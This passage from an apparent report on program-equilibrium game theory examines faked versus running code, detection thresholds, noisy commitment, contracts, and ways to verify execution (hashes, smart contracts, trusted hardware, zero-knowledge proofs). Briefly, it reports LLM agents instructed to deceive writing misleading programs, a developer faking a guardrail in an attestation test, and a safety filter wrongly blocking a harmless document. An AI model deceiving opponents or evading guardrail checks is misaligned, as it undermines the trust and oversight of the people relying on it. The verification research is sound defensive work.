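An entrant that starts at h = 0.2 would enter without a test. If a test that catches 75% of fakes finds nothing, the entrant's probability that the code is real rises to exactly 1/2. If h is 0.1, the test has to catch about 89% of fakes to raise it to 1/2. If h is 1/2 or more, the threat works without a test.

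The size of h depends on whether incumbents gain by bluffing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a successful fake brings an owner 3 instead of 2. In the entry game, a successful fake brings the incumbent 2, the same as a genuine threat that works, so its only reason to bluff is to avoid a price war if an entrant comes in anyway.

Suppose a share e of entrants submit *Enter*, and the rest stay out unless they catch a fake. An incumbent that really runs *Fight* gets 2(1 - e) - e = 2 - 3e on average. An incumbent that displays *Fight* and runs *Accommodate* gets 1 from the entrants that come in regardless. From each of the others it gets 1 if the test catches it and 2 if it doesn't, which adds up to 2 - e - p(1 - e). Running *Fight* is at least as good when

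p ≥ 2e/(1 - e).

If nobody submits *Enter*, any chance of catching a fake makes honesty better than bluffing. If a tenth of entrants submit *Enter*, the test must catch about 22% of fakes, and if a fifth do, it must catch half of them. If a third do, even a perfect test only makes the incumbent indifferent between honesty and bluffing. This agrees with the earlier result that submitting *Fight* is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of entrants will look at the code.

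### Simulations with partial information

Duclaux and colleagues also studied by computer how much a program needs to learn about its opponent before cooperation becomes possible. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here (3, 2, 0 and -1) and eight programs:

- one that always cooperates and one that always defects;
- one that simulates its opponent against the program that always cooperates and copies what the opponent does;
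- one that simulates its opponent against the program that always defects and does the opposite of what the opponent does;
- one that cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with both of those programs;
- one that defects against anyone who would cooperate with the program that always defects, and otherwise looks for signs that the opponent cooperates with friendlier programs;
- one that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, like the proof-searching program of Critch and colleagues;
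- one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

Each program receives a belief about its opponent and adds up the probabilities of the programs on the list that it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a number called the caution parameter. If the total is 0.85, a program with caution 0.8 cooperates and one with caution 0.9 defects. Because it now acts on probabilities, even the program that relies on proofs can lose to a defector that it mistook for a cooperator.

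The belief puts most weight on the programs that resemble the real opponent. In one version, programs resemble each other if they act alike against most of the eight programs, and in the other, if their source code has a similar structure. The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so at a transparency of 0.48 the signal removes about 1.4 bits.

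The researchers computed all the equilibria for each of 101 transparency levels and nine caution levels. They also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. For caution levels of 0.5 and above, the table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
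| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With caution 0.8 and the signal based on behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always end in mutual defection. In three narrow ranges of low transparency, they never settle, and both players cooperate about a fifth of the time.

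A caution of 1 requires full transparency because, with anything less, the belief gives every program at least a small probability, including the one that always defects. A program that requires certainty therefore never cooperates if there is even one program on the list it would refuse to cooperate with.

These numbers don't measure how well cooperation withstands deliberate faking. The signal is blurred, but an owner can change how his program looks only by submitting a different one of the eight. A faker would write a program that resembles a cooperator but defects. If the list contained enough such programs, the theorem about undetectable deviations would apply, and only mutual defection would remain. The transparency levels also can't be compared with the detection threshold of 1/3, because they measure bits of information about the opponent's identity, not the chance of catching a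 fake.

The thresholds depend on the list of programs, and all programs in a run share one caution level, which their owners don't choose. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every transparency level, even full transparency, so the simulated populations reach cooperation because of how they evolve. The outcomes of two pairs of programs also depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be. The table is based on one answer. If the other is correct, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

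### Contracts that the parties can replace in secret

Economists have studied a similar problem in delegation. A principal who hires an agent signs a contract that determines how the agent will want to act. The contract the principal shows to the other side corresponds to the displayed code, and the contract that sets the agent's actual pay corresponds to the running code.

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that any efficient (Pareto optimal) outcome of a game can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium when agents play under contracts that everyone knows about.

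Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract can commit a player if the other side can't see it. For Nash equilibrium outcomes, he concluded that it can't if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard, and if the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions usually fail in practice. Terms that a principal includes only to motivate the agent or to share risk with him can then commit the agent as a side effect.

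Katz's negative result concerns Nash outcomes, so it has the same gap as the theorem about undetectable deviations. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) shows that a hidden contract can support a threat when players move in turn. In its example, player 1 makes either a low offer, which gives 5 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or a high offer, which gives 1 to player 1 and 5 to player 2. If player 2 rejects the offer, both get 0. Player 2 would accept either offer, so player 1 makes the low one.

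Suppose player 2 can hire an agent under one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the agent for rejecting a low offer and accepting a high one, and the weak contract pays him for accepting either. Player 1 can see the agent but not the contract. If he believes the contract is tough with probability q, he expects 5(1 - q) from a low offer and 1 from a high one, so he makes the high offer if q is at least 4/5. The entry game has a lower threshold, 1/2, because the entrant loses as much in a price war as it gains when the incumbent accommodates.

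Koçkesen and Ok argue that player 1 will think the contract is tough because player 2 paid for an agent when he could have accepted low offers himself for free. Player 1 might instead think that player 2 hired the agent by mistake, but Koçkesen and Ok find this implausible, since people usually think before they hire someone.

The signal has a weakness, however. If player 1 believes it and makes the high offer, player 2 gets the same payoff under the tough contract as under the weak one, so he has no reason to prefer either. An incumbent whose bluff nobody tests is in the same position.

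All this assumes that nobody can change the contract once play has begun. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, compare four cases. The table shows what each case implies for the entry game if the incumbent signs a contract with a third party.

| | The entrant sees the contract | The entrant doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can change the contract** | The entrant stays out | The entrant may stay out or enter |
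| **The parties can easily change it after entry** | The entrant enters | The entrant enters |

In the bottom row, visibility makes no difference. Take the earlier contract under which the incumbent pays a third party 3 if it accommodates. After an entry, the incumbent would fight and get -1, and the third party would get nothing. Both do better if they cut the penalty to 1, because the incumbent then accommodates and gets 0, and the third party gets 1. The entrant can work this out, so reading the full contract doesn't deter it.

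Renegotiation can fail if the third party doesn't know what has happened. In another example from Gerratana and Koçkesen, player 1 makes either a poor or a good offer to player 2. Accepting the poor offer is worth 1 to player 2, accepting the good one 3, and rejecting the poor one 0. Player 2 has agreed to pay a third party a fee if she accepts, and 1 less if she rejects, so she does equally well by rejecting a poor offer. She and the third party would together gain 1 if she accepted it, so she might propose a new contract with a lower fee for accepting. But the third party can't see which offer player 1 made. If he believes it was the good one, he expects the full fee under the old contract and refuses to take less. The threat to reject poor offers survives, and player 1 makes the good offer. The same method fails in a second game they study, so the third party's ignorance doesn't always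 protect a threat.

The threat is only partly protected in an entry game from a later presentation by Gerratana and Koçkesen, *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*. The incumbent is one of two types, one of which loses more by fighting, and the third party can't tell them apart. The type that loses more must end up accommodating. In this example, the entrant gets -1 from a price war and 2 if the incumbent accommodates. Even if the other type always fights, the entrant stays out only if it believes the probability of facing that type is at least 2/3.

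*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) comes closest to the case of faked code. In its model, principals announce their contracts publicly but can always renegotiate them in secret, and the agents have private information. The announcement can still commit a principal, depending on how each agent's best action changes with the other agent's action and on whether the opponent's action directly helps or harms the principal.

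An owner can replace his own running code without anyone's agreement, whereas a principal who wants to replace a contract needs the agent's agreement and can be held to the old terms if the agent refuses. The owner could give up this freedom by leaving the code with a third party who must approve any change, preferably one who can't see what the other side has done.

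## What happens if the code is genuine but misread?

Even if every owner displays the code that actually runs, another program can misread it. The copy-checking program is unlikely to misread code because it only compares characters, but one character lost in transmission would make it treat a copy as a different program. Programs that judge what an opponent will do can fail in more ways. They may run out of time before they find a proof, see only part of the code, or rely on a language model's assessment.

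### False alarms and misses

Suppose both owners in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit a copy-checking program whose test sometimes errs. With probability a, it mistakes a true copy for a different program (a false alarm). With probability m, it mistakes a program that always defects for a copy (a miss).

In this game a player gains 3 whenever the other player cooperates and loses 1 whenever he cooperates himself. Two copies each cooperate with probability 1 - a, so each owner gets 3(1 - a) - (1 - a) = 2(1 - a) on average. An owner who switches to a permanent defector never pays the 1 and collects the 3 only when the other program misses, so he gets 3m. Cooperation holds when

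2(1 - a) ≥ 3m.

| False alarms (a) | Misses (m) | Each copy earns | A permanent defector earns | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | Yes |

If the test never raises a false alarm, the condition becomes m ≤ 2/3, which matches the earlier result that a test must catch at least a third of deliberate fakes. Here m must be the miss rate for the defecting program that the test misses most often, because an owner who wants to cheat will look for that program.

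The lenient and strict tests in the last two rows both sustain cooperation, but each owner earns 0.7 more under the lenient one. Every false alarm lowers honest owners' earnings, while misses only affect whether cooperation is stable. Two owners who could agree on a test would therefore pick the one with the fewest false alarms among those that meet the condition.

Each owner individually gains from his own program's false alarms, because the program then defects against one that is probably cooperating. If player 1's program raises false alarms at rate a₁ and player 2's at rate a₂, player 1 gets 3(1 - a₂) - (1 - a₁). With a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4, player 1 gets 0.9 and player 2 gets 2.1, so the owner of the more accurate program earns less.

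A program that cooperates only when it has a proof never misses. Its m is 0, and the condition holds however many false alarms it raises. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* works out one such false alarm, in a case that Critch and colleagues had left open. One program defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and the other cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The argument runs as follows:

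1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the first program's text produces the second program.
2. The proof system treats the two words alike, so making the same swap in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
3. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together, which means that the programs take opposite actions.
4. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

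The cooperative program gets -1 and the program that failed to recognise it gets 3, however long both are allowed to search.

### The cost of punishing comes back

When entrants read the code perfectly, a program that fights entry never has to fight in equilibrium, so the cost of a price war doesn't matter. Suppose instead that, with probability e, the entrant's code-reading program, *Look First*, mistakes *Fight* for a program that accommodates. Entrants that misread the code hurt the incumbent as much as entrants that ignore it, so the incumbent again gets 2 - 3e on average.

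If the incumbent could drop its punishment clause without anyone noticing, it would get 2 - e, the same as a bluffer that nobody catches. At e = 0.1 it would get 1.9 without the clause and gets 1.7 with it, so the clause lowers its payoff by 0.2. This is the loss of 2 that a manager would avoid by overriding the program, multiplied by the 0.1 probability that misreading triggers the clause.

The incumbent could also submit *Accommodate* openly. If entrants misread that program at the same rate, the incumbent gets 1 from those that read it correctly and 2 from those that stay out by mistake, or 1 + e on average. *Fight* is worth submitting only if 2 - 3e ≥ 1 + e, so e can be at most 1/4. If a price war cost the incumbent 100 instead of 1, e could be at most 1/103.

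The Prisoner's Dilemma is much more forgiving. If false alarms and misses are equally common, cooperation survives error rates of up to 0.4.

Owners can reduce these losses with a milder punishment clause. Suppose the incumbent's program fights entry just over half the time. An entrant that reads it correctly still expects slightly less than 0 from entering, so it stays out. If an entrant misreads it and enters, the incumbent gets about 0 on average instead of -1, which raises its expected payoff from 2 - 3e to about 2 - 2e. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a = 0.1 and m = 0.2, a program can cooperate with apparent strangers up to 54% of the time before defection becomes worthwhile. At that rate, two copies earn about 1.91 each instead of 1.8.

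### Why a rational reader might ignore the signal

These calculations assume that the reader acts on what it reads. Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and the next observes the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, dropped the assumption of perfect observation and found that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

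Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example numerically in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The leader and the follower are firms that each choose between two quantities, S and C. A firm would choose S if it could commit first, and C if both firms moved at once. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
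| **Leader chooses C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both choose C and each get 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice, it does best to match that choice. The leader then gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so it commits to S.

Now suppose the follower receives a signal that is right 99% of the time, and consider a possible equilibrium in which the leader always chooses S:

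1. The follower knows the equilibrium, so he knows that the leader has chosen S.
2. If the signal shows C, he concludes that the signal is wrong.
3. He therefore chooses S whatever the signal shows.
4. The leader can switch to C without changing the follower's choice, and gets 6 instead of 5.

So this is not an equilibrium. If the leader always chooses C, the follower always replies with C, and switching to S would lower the leader's payoff from 4 to 3. Both players choosing C is therefore the only pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomises, even if the signal is 99.99% accurate. In general, as long as the follower has a single best reply to each action, the game with noise has the same pure equilibria as the game in which both players move at once.

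The theorem about undetectable deviations also left only the base game's pure equilibria, but it required that the reader couldn't detect a change of action at all. In Bagwell's game the signal nearly always reveals the change, yet a follower who is already certain what the leader did ignores the signal.

*The Fragility of Commitment*, a later article in a management journal, reaches a similar result when the follower can observe the leader perfectly but at a small cost. In many standard games, the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the follower could not observe the leader at all, because a follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to bear that cost. Commitment regains its value if players occasionally make mistakes.

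### The mixed equilibrium and its rivals

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. His example always has such an equilibrium close to full commitment when the noise is small.

With a 99% accurate signal, the leader in this equilibrium chooses S with probability 0.99. A C signal is then equally likely to be a false reading of S (0.99 × 0.01) or a true reading of C (0.01 × 0.99), so the follower is indifferent. He chooses S after an S signal. After a C signal, he chooses S about 49% of the time and C otherwise, which punishes the leader just enough to make it indifferent between S and C. The leader earns about 4.99, nearly the 5 it would get with perfect observation. The follower has a reason to pay attention to the signal because the leader sometimes chooses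 C.

In a third equilibrium, the leader chooses S only 1% of the time and earns about 4.01. Turocy finds that the equilibrium with strong commitment survives as long as the signal is right at least 3/4 of the time. In the entry game, *Fight* was worth submitting only if the signal was at least that accurate.

Van Damme and Hurkens combine two theories of how players choose among equilibria, and the combination selects the equilibrium with strong commitment. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends part of this result to games with more players. Except when there are special coincidences among the payoffs, a game with little noise has equilibria close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a mixed equilibrium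 that keeps the full value of commitment in a contest where the second mover pays for a more or less precise signal.

Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked instead which equilibrium a population would reach by trial and error. They compared three kinds of adjustment:

- When successful strategies spread gradually through a very large population, the equilibrium without commitment attracts every population that starts near it. The range of such starting points doesn't vanish as the noise does. In the standard version of this process, populations near the strong-commitment equilibrium circle it without settling.
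- In a finite population with rare random experiments, the process ends up without commitment if the number of players is larger than 1 divided by the error rate. With 1% noise, this means more than 100 players.
- When players always switch to the best reply to the current population, nearly all starting points lead to strong commitment if the noise is small.

The last process requires players to know exactly how common each strategy is on the other side, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic. In the journal version, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, they conclude that almost all the processes they studied can end without commitment, and that this is often the only possible result.

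### What people do in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim with 142 participants in Berlin. Half were leaders and half followers, and nobody met the same opponent twice. The payoffs had the same structure as Bagwell's example. The leader got 4.80 German marks if both chose S, 3.20 if both chose C, 6.40 for choosing C against S, and 1.60 for choosing S against C.

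In the sessions with noise, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip's number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the opposite on the outside. The follower wrote down a reply before opening the envelope.

| Wrong signals | Rounds | Leaders choosing S, first round | Leaders choosing S, last round | Both chose S, all rounds | Both chose C, all rounds |
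|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

At 10% noise, most leaders began as Bagwell's theory predicts, but with experience they moved towards S as they learned that followers treated the signal as if it were the action. Followers replied with C in only 16 of the 212 cases (7.5%) where the signal showed S, compared with 10.4% of cases where they could see for certain that the leader had chosen S.

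Leaders in the session without noise did not converge on S, which Huck and Müller attribute to boredom with a game that was too simple. The leaders' choices fit the mixed equilibrium fairly well. Too few followers received a C signal to show whether followers randomise as that equilibrium requires.

### Would a program ignore what it reads?

In Bagwell's model, the follower sees a signal and then chooses, but no other player reads the follower's strategy. In a program game, each player's program reads the other's. The argument below applies Bagwell's reasoning to program games and is a derivation rather than a published result.

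His reasoning also applies to the entry game. If the incumbent's owner is certain to submit *Fight*, *Look First* gets -e on average, because it sometimes misreads *Fight* and enters. A program that stays out without reading gets 0. *Fight* doesn't examine the entrant's code, so it doesn't punish an entrant for not reading. The entrant's owner therefore gains by ignoring the incumbent's code.

Unlike in Bagwell's example, deterrence can survive misreading. Bagwell's leader gives up 1 by sticking to S against a follower who always chooses S. But an incumbent facing an entrant that always stays out gets 2 whether it submits *Fight* or *Accommodate*, so "Stay out, fight" is still an equilibrium. The entrant ignores the displayed code, though, just as when faking is free.

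Reading becomes worthwhile when the entrant is unsure which program it faces. Suppose nine in ten incumbents submit *Fight* and a reading is wrong one time in ten. After a reading of "accommodate", the probability of a price war is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 1/2,

which leaves the entrant indifferent. If more than nine in ten fight, the entrant should stay out whatever it reads. A reading can change a sensible entrant's mind about staying out only if accommodating incumbents are more common than errors.

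The copy-checking program is different, because its check is part of the text that the other program checks. Take a = 0.1 and m = 0.2 again. An owner who is sure that he faces a copy might reason, like Bagwell's follower, that any sign of a stranger must be a false alarm, and replace his program with one that always cooperates. But then his program is no longer a copy, so the other program would cooperate only when it mistook the replacement for one. If that happens as often as with a defector, the owner gets 3 × 0.2 - 1 = -0.4 instead of 1.8. A replacement that always defects earns 0.6. Both are still worse than keeping the check if checking takes a little computing time, so in this game that doesn't destroy the commitment either.

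This protection is weaker when programs test each other's behaviour instead of their text, because an unconditional cooperator then passes. If it passes as often as a program that checks, it earns 3(1 - a) - 1 = 2 - 3a, while the checker earns 2 - 2a. The checker's advantage is only a, which falls to zero when reading is perfect.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026) describes the same weakness. When no defectors are around, unconditional cooperators earn as much as conditional ones, so cooperators gain nothing by keeping their conditions, and each unconditional cooperator increases the payoff to a later defector. One remedy is to refuse cooperation to those who cooperate with defectors. The copy-checking program does this automatically, since an unconditional cooperator isn't a copy of it.

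### Language models as readers

For a long time, programs that tried to analyse each other did badly in practice. Glass describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code. The three best entries ignored the code and played at random. Large language models can now read arbitrary code, as well as strategies written in ordinary English.

In Glass's game, one player, the "dictator", either splits 60 equally with the other, the "recipient", or keeps it all. Each strategy is a short document, and a language model reads both players' documents and applies the dictator's strategy to the recipient. Pairing each of nine strategies with every strategy, including itself, gave 81 decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 made them first, then GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated them. Sol agreed with Opus on 79 decisions, Fable agreed with Opus on 78, and Sol and Fable agreed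 with each other on about 94%. All the disagreements concerned borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as one that supports defectors.

Models can agree on a reading and still be wrong, since similar training can lead them to the same mistake. Some pairs of strategies also have more than one correct reading. If each document promises to share exactly when the other would, the texts are consistent with both sides sharing and with both keeping. The models chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the models and not to either strategy. In eight of Fable 5's rounds, all involving one harmless document, a safety filter wrongly blocked the model and another model replaced it.

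Being misread lowers a player's payoff much more in this game than misreading someone else does. Glass measures payoffs on a logarithmic scale, on which sharing takes 0.68 from the dictator and gives the recipient 3.43, so a player loses about five times as much by missing out on one share as by granting one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the ratio is three. An owner does better to write code that others can easily recognise as cooperative than to perfect his own program's ability to read other code.

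In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the code to get the correct answers. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84.2% of the time when they also replaced every other name with a meaningless string. Strategies that act at random were harder to classify. Some models scored below 50% when they answered immediately, but every model asked to reason step by step scored at least 65%.

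Suppose these error rates carried over to a single Prisoner's Dilemma and were split equally between false alarms and misses. An accuracy of 88% would give each copy 1.76 and a program that always defects 0.36, so cooperation would hold easily. Any accuracy above 60% would sustain it. In the entry game, an accuracy of 88% would also support a threat to fight if a price war cost the incumbent 1. If it cost 100, the threat would need an accuracy of about 99%, which none of the models reached. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read code more accurately.

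The strategies in the benchmark came from a public library and were not written to fool a language model. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for ten rounds of play, with each agent able to read its opponent's previous program. Only the agents instructed to deceive often wrote programs meant to mislead, and they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. They faced the same opponent again in the next round, so the result doesn't show how well such a program would do in a game played once.

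## How can a reader check that the code shown is the code that runs?

In Tennenholtz's model, code cannot be faked, because a shared computer runs the same files that the programs read. Later work often assumes that the code shown is genuine without including such a computer. Critch and colleagues, for example, stipulate that every agent carries a valid copy of its own source code.

Firms with separate computers need another way to check that the code shown is the code that runs. In the entry game, the entrant wants to know that the incumbent will run *Fight* and that no manager can override it.

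### A neutral party that runs both programs

The closest substitute is an operator whom both firms trust:

1. Each firm sends the operator its program before a deadline.
2. The operator gives each program the other's text and runs both.
3. The operator announces the two actions and publishes both texts.

Both firms must trust the operator to keep each program secret until the deadline and to accept no replacements afterwards. If the programs don't randomise, the firms don't have to trust the operator to run them correctly, because anyone can rerun the published code and catch a false result.

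The firms can also spread their trust over several operators. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes replicated execution, in which several providers do the same computation and a referee settles any dispute. This works if at least one provider is honest, but honest providers must get identical results. Large AI models usually compute with rounded numbers (floating point), and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that their results can change with the software routine, the number of requests the machine handles together and the order in which it adds numbers. If one token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's answer changes, all the later ones can change too.

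Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs need not be the authority that carries out the chosen strategies. In his disk-space example, one machine can do both. In the entry game, the operator can announce "fight", but the incumbent's managers set the prices, so they can override the announcement unless they hand pricing to the operator too.

### A published hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, the file's hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An owner can therefore publish a hash to fix a text without showing it, and two firms can use this to do without the operator's deadline:

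1. Each firm adds a long random number to the text of its program and publishes the hash of the result.
2. Once both hashes are public, each firm reveals its text and its random number.
3. Each firm computes the hash of what the other revealed and compares it with the published one.

Without the random number, the entrant could hash *Fight* and *Accommodate* itself and see which hash the incumbent had published. The random number prevents this, so neither firm can learn the other's program and then change its own. The firm that reveals second can still refuse to reveal, so each program should treat a refusal as a failed test.

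The incumbent can publish a hash of its program before it sees the entrant's program, and reveal the text later. If the revealed text has the same hash, the incumbent chose that text in advance. The entrant has to trust only the hash function to know this. But the incumbent can publish the hash of *Fight*, reveal *Fight* and run *Accommodate*, because the hash doesn't show which program the computer runs.

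A hash is more useful after the incumbent has acted, because anyone can then run the revealed text of *Fight* on the entrant's text, get "fight", and compare this with what the incumbent did. If the incumbent has left a deposit of more than 2 with a third party, who keeps it when the output and the action differ, accommodating leaves the incumbent worse off than a price war. The deposit serves the same purpose as the penalty contract described earlier, and the parties could renegotiate it in the same way.

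### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. When someone calls the contract, the computers all run the code from that record on the same input and store the result they agree on, so nobody can display one version of the code and run another. The reader still has to trust that no group of dishonest operators controls the network.

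In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) treat a smart contract as a cut in the game tree that removes some of its owner's later moves. In the entry game, the incumbent's contract removes "accommodate", which keeps the entrant out. They prove that a player with such a contract does as well as a leader who commits to a strategy before the game.

In this model, other players care only about which actions a contract makes impossible, so a contract that removes no actions is equivalent to no contract. *Fight* removes no actions if its text includes a line that lets the manager choose "accommodate" after all.

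To find such a line, the entrant has to read the contract and everything it depends on. A programmer can write a contract that passes every call to a second contract and lets the owner change which second contract it uses. The owner can then change what the first contract does without editing its text.

The blockchain also records which contract came first. As in the commitment games of Arieli and colleagues, the firm that commits first gets the outcome it prefers. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that going first is never a disadvantage, since a player can deploy an empty contract. Making the order public prevents the accidental price war that results when one firm plays *Enter* and the other plays *Fight*.

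A smart contract directly controls only what the blockchain records, which is mostly money. That is enough for some games. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) studies games in which players invest in a common project and each player's contract reacts to what the others put in. Such contracts can imitate the trigger strategies of repeated games in a single round, and in some games a player can use one without risk. A contract could also hold the incumbent's deposit and keep it if the incumbent accommodates the entrant. But a price war happens outside the blockchain, so someone would have to report the incumbent's prices to the contract, and the entrant would have to trust that report.

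Blockchains also limit how long a contract may run. A copy-checking program needs very little time, but a program that searches for long proofs about its opponent might not finish.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected region of a computer, which the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Its main use in a program game would be remote attestation, a procedure that lets a distant reader check which code the region loaded. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the steps:

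1. The hardware loads the program and records a hash of it, the "measurement".
2. The program receives its input and computes its output.
3. The hardware issues a document that contains the measurement and a hash of the input and output, and signs it with a protected key.
4. The reader checks the signature against the maker's published certificate, compares the measurement with a hash computed from the public source code, and checks the hash of the input and output.

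The reader can also send a fresh random number for the hardware to include in the document. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, this stops the other side from reusing an old document.

Jin and colleagues tested the procedure on a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's answers and that the agent's developer might falsely claim to use. They ran the guardrail in Amazon's version of the protected region and imitated a cheating developer. The reader's checks caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 to the signed document and all 100 to the agent's answer. Running in the protected region made the system 34% slower on average. Producing a document took about 0.1 seconds and checking it took 0.005 seconds, but the rented machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

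The reader has to trust the maker of the hardware, the design of the protected region and, in this test, Amazon. But *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guarantees of trusted hardware may not always hold in practice.

The measurement covers only the code the hardware loads at the start. In the test, the developer's own agent entered the protected region later and stayed secret, so the reader learned that the guardrail had run but not what the agent was. A reader who doesn't know the text behind a hash also learns nothing from the hash alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a remedy for owners who want to keep their code private, in which the code is audited and the result is attached to its hash.

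In the entry game, attestation can show that genuine hardware ran *Fight* on the entrant's text and that the output was "fight", but not that the incumbent's shops will follow this output. The incumbent could run *Accommodate* on a second machine, use that machine's output to set its prices, and send the entrant the attestation document from the first.

### Proofs of execution

A cryptographic proof of execution replaces trust in hardware with mathematics. Xia and colleagues describe the general method, which works roughly as follows:

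1. The owner publishes a commitment to the program, such as a hash.
2. The owner runs the program and writes the run as a very large set of equations, which hold only if every step followed the program.
3. The owner commits to all the intermediate values and then answers random challenges about them. False values would almost certainly fail.
4. The reader checks the answers, which usually takes much less work than repeating the run.

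The reader has to trust the cryptographic assumptions and the checking software. Anyone can check the proof later, and a "zero-knowledge" proof also hides the program. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how a company could use such a proof with a secret AI model. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and attaches a proof to each answer.

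Such a proof is unnecessary for *Fight* because the entrant can run its few lines of code. Proofs are useful when the program is secret or too large for the reader to run, as language models often are. The table shows published figures for the resources these proofs require.

| System | Model and input | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
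| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights), 1,024 tokens | 58.8 s | about 18.8 MB | about 21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion weights), 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |

The figures for zkLLM, a system from 2024, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Merbaum and colleagues give the times for FlashProve, which Anthropic released in 2026. Solberg gives FlashProve's proof size and the figures for his own system, Sable. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after the input, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply. FlashProve also takes less time per input when it handles many inputs together. Solberg reports 111 tokens per second for 24 inputs, or about 9 seconds per input.

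Proving a computation with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running it. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public hardware rental prices. That is affordable for an occasional decision, such as whether to start a price war, but expensive for every chatbot reply.

A proof also requires a program with exactly one correct result for each input. Solberg therefore replaces the floating-point model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard test text, the two versions agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. An owner who displays the original model but proves a run of the whole-number version has proved a run of a different program, which could choose "accommodate" where the displayed one would choose "fight". To avoid this, he has to display the whole-number version and use it for the real decision.

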